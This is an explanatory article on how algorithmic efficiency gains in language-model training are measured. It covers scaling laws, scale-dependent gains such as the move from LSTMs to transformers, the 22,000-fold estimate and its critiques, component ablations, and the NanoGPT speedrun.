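# Algorithmic gains that grow with scale: how much of AI's efficiency progress depends on compute

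## What does it mean for an algorithm to be worth extra compute?

Algorithmic progress in language models is the fall, over time, in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Researchers usually express it as a multiplier. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation that an older method needs for the same result, the new method is worth ten times the compute. For many small improvements, the multiplier seems to be roughly the same at any scale. For a few larger ones, above all the replacement of LSTM neural networks by transformers, it appears to grow with the size of the training run. Researchers disagree about how much of the past decade's measured progress came from gains that grow in this way. The answer affects who benefits from new algorithms, what a limit on computing power would achieve, and how far anyone can extrapolate past trends.

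### Loss, compute and the scaling law

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability it gives to the correct next token. The loss measures the remaining error as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. A loss of 3 means that the correct token got a probability of about 5 per cent, as a geometric average, and a loss of 2 means about 13.5 per cent.

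Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a rule of thumb for transformers that almost everyone in the field now uses. It is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, so the total is 6N per token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule leaves out the tables that turn tokens into vectors, as well as some operations that increase with the length of the text, which add little unless the model is small.

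A budget of C operations can pay for a large model that sees little text or a small model that sees a lot. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with a formula of this shape:

L = E + P/N^α + Q/D^β

Here P, Q, α and β are constants. The term with N is the penalty for having a finite model, and the term with D is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the entropy of the text itself: even an ideal predictor cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will pick. For every budget there is a split between N and D that gives the lowest loss, the compute-optimal allocation. If a developer keeps to that split as the budget grows, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the formula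 reduces to one in compute alone:

L − E = A·C^(−a), where a = αβ/(α+β)

This form of the scaling law matters most for algorithmic progress. L − E is the excess loss, the part that better training could still remove, and a is the scaling exponent. With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), a is about 0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the excess loss. On logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line that slopes downwards, and a larger exponent makes it steeper.

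E is estimated by fitting the curve, not observed directly, and it differs between datasets. Hoffmann and colleagues got 1.69, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used 1.9 for a different collection of web text. Subtracting a floor makes the same curve look steeper, so an exponent means little without its E. Kaplan and colleagues subtracted no floor and found an exponent for compute of about 0.05. Comparing this with 0.154 would wrongly suggest that models had begun to learn three times as fast.

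The other caution is that the law is a description of data. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that theorists have not settled why this kind of loss should follow a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, recommends reading the law as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw slight curvature in the relation between compute and loss. A straight line fitted over three or four orders of magnitude is decent evidence about that range, but weaker evidence about the next five orders of magnitude.

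### The LSTM and the transformer

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and keeps information from earlier tokens in memory cells. Learned gates control what enters and leaves each cell, and each cell connects to itself with a fixed weight of one. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that this fixed weight lets the training signal pass back through many steps without vanishing or exploding.

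*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which drops step-by-step processing. At each position, the network computes a weight for every position it is allowed to use and combines their contents according to those weights. It can therefore draw on any earlier token in a single operation, however far back, and during training it can process all positions in parallel.

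The transformer's parallelism saves wall-clock time but does not by itself reduce the number of operations. Its better use of distant context should show up in a count of FLOP, and Kaplan and colleagues found an early sign of this advantage. With equal numbers of parameters, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but could not match them on later tokens.

### The compute-equivalent gain

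The compute-equivalent gain of a new algorithm measures its improvement over an old one, called the reference algorithm. It is the compute the reference algorithm needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute the new one needs to reach the same performance. "Algorithm" here means everything except the compute, including the architecture, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the split between parameters and tokens.

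In practice, people have often estimated the gain from whatever pairs of models were available. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a study of enhancements that developers apply after the main training run, looks for published cases in which a smaller model with the enhancement beats a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's gives a lower bound on the gain. This method is sensible when data are scarce, but it gives only one number, for the scale of those two models.

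Gundlach and colleagues therefore distinguish the gain function, which gives the gain at every compute budget, from the gain multiplier, which is the value of that function at one budget or, equivalently, at one level of performance. The multiplier can be quite sensitive to the point at which it is measured, even in a careful study. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 an image classifier needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. They also noted that AlexNet had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the same calculation would have given 30 instead of 44.

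For two algorithms that both obey a power law, one can write the gain function down exactly. Suppose they train on the same data and share the same E:

old: L − E = A_old·C^(−a_old)

new: L − E = A_new·C^(−a_new)

Train the new algorithm with compute C and let g be the gain, so that the old algorithm needs g·C to match it. Setting the two excess losses equal gives

A_old·(g·C)^(−a_old) = A_new·C^(−a_new)

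and solving for g gives

g(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/a_old) · C^(a_new/a_old − 1)

The first factor is a constant, the ratio of the coefficients raised to the power 1/a_old. Because a_old is small, modest differences in loss become large differences in compute. If both exponents are 0.1, a new algorithm whose excess loss is 10 per cent lower at every budget is worth about 2.9 times the compute, and a 1 per cent error in measuring the excess loss changes the estimated gain by about 10 per cent.

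Only the second factor depends on scale. If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is scale-invariant, meaning it is the same at every budget. If the new algorithm's exponent is larger, the gain keeps growing with C for as long as both power laws hold. If it is smaller, the gain shrinks as C grows, and the new algorithm eventually becomes worse than the old one.

### A worked example

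Suppose a new algorithm has a gain of 10 at 10^18 FLOP and an exponent 1.25 times that of the old one. Its gain then grows as C^0.25. Raising the budget from 10^18 to 10^24 FLOP multiplies the gain by (10^6)^0.25 = 10^1.5, or about 32, which brings it to about 316.

| Compute used with the new algorithm (FLOP) | Compute the old algorithm needs to match it (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^14 | 1 |
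| 10^18 | 10^19 | 10 |
| 10^22 | 10^24 | 100 |
| 10^24 | 3.16 × 10^26 | 316 |

The table also shows a trap. Asked for the gain "at 10^24 FLOP", one person may look at the last row, where the new model has used 10^24, and answer 316. Another may look at the row above, where the old model has used 10^24, and answer 100. Both are right about the same pair of algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues define their function in terms of the old algorithm's budget: a model trained the new way with C/f(C) matches a model trained the old way with C. Under that convention the formula becomes

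f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/a_new) · C^(1 − a_old/a_new)

and in the example the gain grows as C^0.2 rather than C^0.25. For a scale-invariant gain the choice makes no difference, which may be why people often leave it unstated. Once the exponents differ, a figure for the gain is incomplete until one knows whose budget it refers to.

Nobody would check the bottom row by experiment, since that would mean using 3 × 10^26 FLOP on an obsolete method. Gains at the scale of the largest models are therefore nearly always extrapolated from fitted curves. The gain may even be undefined at some levels of performance, because if the old algorithm's loss levels off above the loss the new one reaches, no amount of compute will let the old one match it.

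### Effective compute

Multiplying the physical compute by the gain gives the effective compute, which is how much the old algorithm would have needed to match the new model. The gain must be measured at the new model's compute budget, because that is the compute actually used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses the same calculation in its newsletter to explain why better software is equivalent to more compute.

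In an early calculation of this kind, Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs by the 25-fold drop in the compute needed to match AlexNet. But the 25-fold gain was measured on small image classifiers trained to the level of a 2012 network, so the product is correct only if the same gain holds for the largest runs. Hernandez and Brown labelled this part of their paper speculative and thought 25 was probably too low, partly because efficiency in machine translation had improved faster. For comparisons in which the old method would need an astronomical amount of compute, they advised looking at the whole scaling curve instead of a single point.

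When an algorithm's gain grows with scale, effective compute can rise faster than physical compute without any new invention. In the worked example, a developer who adopts the new algorithm at 10^18 FLOP and then only buys more machines until the budget reaches 10^24 FLOP increases physical compute a million times and effective compute about 32 million times. An observer who credits the extra growth to algorithmic progress would report a 32-fold improvement in algorithms over that period. The same observer would report no improvement if the reference were the new algorithm.

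### Three ways for a curve to move

An improvement can move the line on the logarithmic plot towards lower compute by the same distance everywhere. One well-run test at any scale is then enough to find the gain.

A new algorithm can also change the slope, so that the gap between the two lines grows with compute. The transformer seems to have done this relative to the LSTM, since Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM in small training runs. Even a modest change in slope can matter. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method worth 2 times the compute at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 times at 10^25. By the formula above, an exponent 27 per cent larger than the old one is enough to produce that increase.

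A better allocation of the budget is a separate case. It does not change how loss depends on parameters and tokens, but it corrects a rule for dividing compute between them that strays further from the best split as budgets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues replaced such a rule, proposed by Kaplan and colleagues. The saving from this kind of correction also changes with scale, though not as a single power of C.

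A researcher with a modest budget cannot tell these cases apart from one measurement. A gain of 10 at 10^18 FLOP is compatible with a gain of 10 at 10^24 and with a gain of 316. A test at a smaller scale can be even more misleading, because lines with different slopes cross. In the worked example they cross at 10^14 FLOP, so anyone who tried the new algorithm with less compute than that would have found it inferior and perhaps dropped it.

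Statistical studies of past models face a similar problem because they have to assume what form progress takes before they can measure it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) assumed that algorithms improve steadily with the calendar year while the scaling exponents stay fixed, which amounts to a parallel shift. They also tested versions of their model in which progress could change the exponents, and these fitted the data about as well.

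## Where does the estimate of a 22,000-fold gain come from?

Algorithmic progress in language models is often summarized by an estimate that, by 2023, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 over roughly a decade. Ho and colleagues calculated this figure by fitting a trend to the results of published models, working out how quickly this compute requirement was halving, and extending that rate across nine years. They did not observe a gain that large in their data. Their method grew out of two earlier studies of image classifiers.

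### From one target to a fitted trend

Hernandez and Brown measured their 44-fold gain directly. They trained public implementations of well-known image classifiers with nearly identical settings and counted the operations each had used when it first matched AlexNet. The target was 79.1 per cent top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network of 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, which gives 44. Over seven years, the number of operations needed therefore halved roughly every 16 months.

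Such measurements also depend on details that have little to do with architecture. When Hernandez and Brown replaced abrupt drops in the learning rate with a smooth decline, the measured efficiency of many networks rose two- to fourfold, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

The choice of target can matter even more. Hernandez and Brown repeated their measurement with the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network, as the target and were surprised to get almost the same halving time, 17 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried a wider range of targets and found that the halving time varied much more. By their estimate, the compute needed for 60 per cent top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's single best guess, halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved every 0.67 months. Old networks can reach an easy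 target with more compute, so algorithms seem to matter little, but they may never reach a hard one, in which case almost all the progress is attributed to algorithms.

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted one curve to all levels of accuracy at once, using 124 classifiers that developers had tested on the ImageNet collection of images. They took each network at the scale its developers had published, because some methods pay off only in large training runs. One example they gave was a miniature vision transformer, which did badly when it got no more compute than a digit recogniser from 1989. In their equation accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and the logarithm of effective compute is

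constant + 0.159·(year − 2012) + 0.154·ln(compute)

In this equation, one calendar year has the same effect as multiplying the compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, because each adds 0.159. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many resampled versions of the data. Across these fits, algorithms doubled effective compute every 9 months on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.6 to 25 months.

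The estimate depends on dividing the effect of a year by the effect of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares such estimates to the Solow residual, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Such estimates count any improvement that compute does not explain as algorithmic progress, so if the fit gets the effect of compute wrong, the estimate of algorithmic progress is wrong too.

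### Effective parameters and effective data

Ho and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers, with results on three standard test sets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank. Only 231 of the models had the publication date, parameter count, amount of training data and perplexity that the analysis needed. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other. A little over half of the usable models were not transformers, and most of those were recurrent networks such as the LSTM.

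Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced the parameters N and tokens D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year Y:

N_eff = N·e^(r_N·(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D·e^(r_D·(Y − Y0))

L = P/N_eff^α + Q/D_eff^β

Y0 is a reference year, and r_N and r_D are the rates at which algorithms make parameters and data more effective. The irreducible loss E is left out because the data were too weak to estimate it, and including it barely changed the doubling time. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate r_N + r_D, and its doubling time is ln 2/(r_N + r_D).

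The regression estimates the effect of a year on each penalty, and dividing that effect by the penalty's exponent gives the rates r_N and r_D. With the published coefficients, r_N is 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06 a year, and r_D is 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 a year. Their sum, 0.96, implies a doubling time of 8.7 months. Resampling the data gave a median of 8.4 months and a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

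Neither year effect differs significantly from zero on its own, and in the resampled fits one goes up when the other goes down. Only their combined effect is reasonably stable. The data therefore cannot support a literal reading of these coefficients, which would mean that nearly all the progress came from better use of data. Erdil and Besiroglu found the reverse for images.

The yearly improvement behind the estimate is also small. In the fitted equation, one calendar year lowers the parameter penalty by 0.4 per cent and the data penalty by 3.6 per cent, so the loss falls by less than 4 per cent a year. Because the equation's exponents are so small, that is still equivalent to a 2.7-fold annual gain in compute, and other small influences on the loss can change the estimate a great deal. One such influence is context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use. Ho and colleagues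 roughly calculated that longer contexts alone could have lowered the loss each year by 10 to 60 per cent as much as algorithmic progress did. Some of that is surely algorithmic progress too, since new methods made long contexts practical.

### Ninety ways to fit the same data

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 specifications of their equation, which differed in whether progress acted on parameters, on data or on both, and in whether each test set had its own constants and exponents. They chose among them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the equation to all models but one, predicting the result for the one left out, and repeating this for every model. The specification they preferred explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the held-out results. Another scored very slightly better, but it had two more parameters and gave a separate rate of progress for each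 test set.

Cross-validation tests how well an equation predicts the loss, but it reveals much less about the rate of progress. Equations that predict about equally well can disagree on how much of the improvement to attribute to time and how much to the compute budget. These effects are hard to separate because the larger models in the historical record were also the later ones. The ten best specifications together gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months, close to the preferred specification's estimate, but with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

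They also checked the result without a statistical model, by looking for later models that matched an earlier one's perplexity with less compute. The compute needed to match a language model halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. These observed savings fall in the same range as the fitted trend, but they vary by a factor of 2.5 depending on the reference model, a problem Erdil and Besiroglu had pointed out for images.

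Ho and colleagues examined how much of the trend the arrival of the transformer could explain. They estimated its contribution separately, at about sevenfold, and looked for a change of pace by splitting the period at each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they described the test as underpowered. When they left the transformers out, the doubling time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but its interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the fit could not establish that there had been any progress.

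### From a doubling time to 22,000

The headline figure comes from compounding the doubling time over 2014–2023. Ho and colleagues chose 2014 because it is the year of the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute, and they called the extrapolation naive. Nine years is 108 months, so a doubling time of T months gives a gain of 2^(108/T). Small changes in T have a huge effect:

| Doubling time (months) | Which estimate | Gain over nine years |
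|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | Slow end, all specifications, conference version | 28 |
| 14 | Slow end, preferred specification, first version | 210 |
| 8.4 | Median, preferred specification, first version | 7,400 |
| 7.5 | Median, all specifications, conference version | 22,000 |
| 6.1 | Median, preferred specification, conference version | 210,000 |
| 5 | Fast end, preferred specification, first version | 3 million |
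| 1.7 | Fast end, all specifications, conference version | about 10^19 |

The table compares the March 2024 version with the one that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later that year. Both give 22,000, although the other numbers changed. The first version's 8.4 months would give only about 7,400. The figure of 22,000 matches the conference version's median of 7.5 months across all specifications. The median for the preferred specification fell to 6.1 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.3 to 11.3.

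Both versions' abstracts give a halving time of about 8 months, but the first has a 95 per cent interval of around 5 to 14 months and the conference version has a 90 per cent interval of around 2 to 22. (The body of the conference version gives nearly the same range, 1.7 to 22.5, as a 95 per cent interval, so one of the labels is probably a slip.) The conference version's range is wider because it covers uncertainty about the right equation, whereas the first version's takes the preferred equation as given. The wider range is fairer, since nobody knows the right equation. Ho and colleagues thought there was reason to doubt its fast end, near 2 months, and the last row of the table shows why.

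Gundlach and colleagues also apply the 22,000-fold gain to a different period, 2012–2023, which spans the whole dataset and is two years longer than the period in the original calculation. The gain works out to about 3.0-fold a year over nine years, but about 2.5-fold a year over eleven.

Ho and colleagues did not find a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, anywhere in their dataset. Observing a 22,000-fold gain directly would require, for example, a model trained with 2014 methods on 10^22 FLOP and a 2023 model that matched it with about 4.5 × 10^17. The range between those two figures is almost exactly the one that contains 80 per cent of the dataset's models with known compute. Researchers in 2014 did not have 10^22 FLOP available for a language model, so the comparison does not exist.

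The equation gives large and small models of the same date the same multiplier, which Ho and colleagues warned is probably wrong. Some older tricks, such as particular tokenizers and hyperparameter settings, may stop helping as models grow, and some recent ones may do little in small training runs. LSTMs and convolutional networks can even beat transformers when compute is scarce. Ho and colleagues therefore saw no compelling evidence that anyone could now train a very small model to match a much larger one by applying every modern method. The 22,000-fold figure is best read as a trend among models that were themselves growing, not as the gain between 2014 and 2023 for a developer with a fixed small budget.

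### If better labs choose different budgets

A separate objection concerns the labs behind the models. In the equation, every lab that publishes on a given date has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, thinks this is hard to believe, since it would put Anthropic, xAI and university groups on the same level in 2025. He lets each lab deviate from the trend by an amount ε, which is positive when the lab uses its data better than others do at the time. If one ignores the parameter penalty and the irreducible loss, the equation becomes

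ln L = ln Q − β·ln D − β_year·(Y − Y0) − β·ε

where β_year is the effect of a year and the rate of progress is β_year/β. The regression cannot include ε because nobody observes it. That would do no harm if ε were unrelated to D. But a lab decides how much data and compute to use after it has seen, in small experiments, how good its algorithms are.

Whitfill shows that the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low if labs with better algorithms also train on more data. The regression then attributes to data some of the gains that come from the algorithms, so the estimate of β is too high, and dividing by it makes progress look too slow. The estimate of progress is too high in the opposite case, where a lab with better algorithms can win with modest amounts of data and so has less reason to scale. Whitfill considers both cases plausible and does not claim to know which one dominates.

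Whitfill ran simulations to see how large the bias could be, using the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues and a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The regression estimate was 16.5 per cent a year when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. Compounded over nine years, the true rate gives a gain of about 57-fold, while the two estimates give about 4-fold and 4,300-fold. Whitfill warns against taking the exact size of the bias too seriously, because it depends on how much labs differ, which he had to assume.

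He does offer one clue about the real direction. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, and so avoid this kind of selection, give a β of around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. If the smaller value is a product of selection, their rate of progress would be about nine times too high. Because this error is in the growth rate, it compounds, and a rate one-ninth as fast over the same nine years would give a gain of about 3-fold instead of 22,000-fold.

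That would nearly eliminate the headline figure, but the ninefold correction is uncertain. Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate and notes that the two studies could differ for many other reasons. With the exponent of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the factor would be seven. The experiments also subtracted an irreducible loss, which steepens the curve. Ho and colleagues did not, although they got similar exponents when they tried it. They explained this by saying that most of their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow laws look much alike.

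Whitfill's algebra gives another reason for doubt. For selection alone to push β from 0.37 down to 0.04, a model trained on ten times as much text as its contemporaries would, on average, have to use each token about eight times less efficiently. A negative relation that strong is not believable, at least as a description of how labs choose their budgets, though a weaker one is. It seems more likely that selection explains part of the gap and the form of the equation explains much of the rest. Still, an observational estimate can be badly wrong in either direction. Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers set the compute or the algorithm themselves.

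### Later estimates of the rate

Researchers have nonetheless kept using the 2024 estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools that estimate's 8.4 months with Erdil and Besiroglu's 9 months for images and a figure based on the price of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which also uses prices, tracks what users pay for a given benchmark score, restricts the comparison to open models to control for competition, and divides out the falling price of hardware. This leaves an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year. The result agrees well with the training-side estimates, but it measures the cost of running a finished model, so it only weakly confirms how fast training became cheaper.

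Other estimates are much further apart. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, places many benchmarks on a common scale and gets rates higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute, and finds that the compute required halves every two months. This estimate depends on subjective weights for the capability levels, and such trend lines are often fitted to only a handful of models.

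Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. Their error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some trend lines drawn through a few models even imply 30,000-fold, but he treats these as obvious outliers. He concedes that Whitfill's argument is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper, but he still thinks that progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different methods all allow for it. A simple comparison also supports this view, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b beats GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge after a similar amount of training compute, which works out to a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

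Ho's own best guess, which is not Epoch AI's official position, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It covers more than the 2024 figure because it includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner. Ho finds the number hard to believe when he applies it to actual models. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two networks do not look that different.

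## What do separately measured improvements add up to?

Another way to estimate algorithmic progress is to rebuild the old methods and test them against the new ones. Gundlach and colleagues did this for several of the best-known changes between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, the changes they tested together gave the same gain as using about 8 times the compute. Adding rough estimates for changes they could not test brings the total to about 76 times, about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold headline figure.

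### One component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an older alternative and trained each version at several learning rates on C4, a large collection of web text. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them reached.

The largest gain came from normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a workable range. Normalizing before each block of the network instead of after it was equivalent to training with 1.87 times the compute. AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, gave a gain of 1.67 times over SGD, which uses the same step size for all of them. Rotary position encoding, which marks the order of tokens by rotating the vectors that attention compares, gave a gain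 of 1.44 times over the original transformer's sinusoidal encoding, which adds a fixed wave pattern to each token's vector. SwiGLU, an activation function that multiplies a layer's intermediate values by a learned gate, gave a gain of 1.17 times over the simpler GeLU. Three common learning-rate schedules, which set how the step size rises and falls during training, differed by less than 5 per cent.

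These numbers depend on the set-up. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates for rotary encoding that range from 10 to 70 per cent. They expect the gain to vary with the length of the text, and their own sequences were only 128 tokens long. They also cite work in which SGD nearly matches Adam when well tuned, so some of the 1.67 may reflect how hard SGD is to tune.

The models were also tiny, with 3.6 million parameters. Most of these were probably in the table that represents each token as a list of numbers, since a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens needs 3.2 million parameters even at 64 numbers per token. That would leave only a few hundred thousand for the attention and feed-forward layers, where most of the changes act. At a loss of 5.3, the models gave the correct token a probability of about 0.5 per cent.

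### Why the gains do not multiply

Improvements measured separately can combine to less than the product of their gains, although researchers often assume that independent gains multiply, so that a 2-fold gain and a 3-fold gain make a 6-fold one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by building a "Retro Transformer", which kept AdamW but reverted the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as this older one, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold.

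A comparison of the modern transformer with an LSTM showed a similar shortfall, with a predicted gain of 21.7 and a measured gain of 7.9.

The second comparison adds little independent evidence, though. The prediction includes a gain of about 6.1 for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer (21.7 / 3.55), and dividing 7.9 by 1.33 gives about 5.9 for the same step. These gains are almost equal, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four components in both comparisons.

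Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the components of each design suit one another. Their analogy is that a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in the original Model T. Replacing one modern component with an older one would then reduce efficiency in two ways, because the old component is worse and because it does not fit the rest. As an example of a poor fit, they note that Adam helps transformers but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also interprets the result as two packages, each made of components that work particularly well together.

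A made-up example with two components shows how this could produce the numbers. Suppose that two changes together make training 1.33 times as efficient as the older design, but either one alone clashes with that design and cuts efficiency to 0.7 times its original level. Removing either change from the modern design then lowers efficiency from 1.33 to 0.7, so each change appears to give a 1.9-fold gain. The two apparent gains multiply to 3.6, although the true combined gain is 1.33. Someone who added the changes one at a time to the old design would measure 0.7 each time and might reject both. If the hypothesis is right, removing components from a modern model exaggerates their combined value, and adding them one at a time to an old model understates it.

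The four components together gain less than the product of their separate gains, but the experiment does not establish how much less. Gundlach and colleagues got the 1.33 and the 7.9 from scaling curves fitted to the best results across many model sizes, whereas the component gains come from runs at a single small size. They report in a footnote that individual training curves would have given 2.7 instead of 1.33 and 5.9 instead of 7.9. The four components would then deliver about three-quarters of the predicted 3.55 instead of little more than a third.

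### A total of about 76

The 7.9-fold gain leaves out three kinds of progress that were hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, add a factor of about 2. Better training data adds about 3, and better tokenizers, which split text into tokens, add about 1.6. The product is

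7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

and 22,000 divided by 76 is about 290.

Gundlach and colleagues call the borrowed estimates for data and tokenizers highly uncertain and leave both out of their main totals. Without them, the small-scale gain is only about 16-fold. Byrnes argues that the tokenizer estimate is too high because he understands it to compare good practice with a tokenizer built from English text alone and then used on many languages. In a benchmark he looked at, a recent tokenizer and GPT-2's from 2019 differed by 0 to 15 per cent in how compactly they encoded text.

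The total also multiplies separately estimated gains, a method that failed for the four components. The table below repeats the calculation with each figure for the tested changes, keeping the borrowed factors at their combined value of 9.6.

| Gain of the modern transformer over the LSTM | How it was obtained | Total gain | Gap to 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | Individual training curves | 57 | 390-fold |
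| 7.9 | Fitted scaling curves | 76 | 290-fold |
| 21.7 | Product of separate gains | 208 | 106-fold |

Interactions between components therefore explain little of the shortfall. Even if the gains had multiplied perfectly, the total would still be about 100 times too small.

### What could fill the gap

The gap may be smaller than it appears, because the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range compounds to only 28-fold, which is less than 76-fold. The experiments are therefore inconsistent with Ho and colleagues' central estimate but not with their whole range.

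Untested innovations could account for some of the rest, but it would take about 22 more improvements, each worth 1.3 times the compute and all multiplying fully, to make up a factor of 290. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed many methods that the ablations had missed, including the newer optimizer Muon and several refinements of mixture-of-experts models. One of Gundlach's co-workers replied that such methods were important but outside the study's scope, because the study and the estimate it set out to explain both stop in 2023. Methods invented after that year therefore cannot explain the gap.

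Longer contexts, which Ho and colleagues also considered, are a better candidate, because a model trained on 128-token sequences cannot benefit from them. Byrnes puts methods that made long contexts practical in a separate category. He thinks they were probably very important but does not know how to quantify them.

The LSTM in the experiments may also be better than those available at the start of the period, because it trains with AdamW and a cosine learning-rate schedule, neither of which existed in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues also left out dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, because it made the LSTM perform worse. A small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with the settings an earlier study recommended. Using a better-trained LSTM is fair for comparing architectures, but it leaves progress in learning how to train LSTMs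 out of the total.

Gundlach and colleagues favour scale as the explanation for the 290-fold gap. They ran the ablations at about 10^15 FLOP and put the compute of a notable 2023 model at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 13 million times as much. For scale alone to close the gap, the combined gain would have to grow roughly as compute to the power 0.35 over that range. The four reverted components do not seem to produce such growth, because the modern and Retro transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent. If scale is the explanation, most of the growth has to come from the move to transformers or from the way developers divide compute between parameters and tokens.

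### The NanoGPT speedrun

Researchers chose which innovations to test in the ablations, so the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition in which anyone can submit a change, is a useful check on how much they missed. Contributors try to train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In the main track, the model must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and may have only about as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 (124 million).

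The speed records start from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The last took 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than Karpathy's run. A post collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds in June 2026, about 35 times faster than Karpathy's run.

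The gains in the speedrun multiply to the total because each contributor has to beat a recipe that already includes the earlier improvements. That avoids the problem with the ablations, but it does not show how much credit each change deserves, since the value of a change depends on what the recipe already included. The record also omits failed attempts, as METR points out, and ideas that would have worked only in combination with others that nobody had tried yet.

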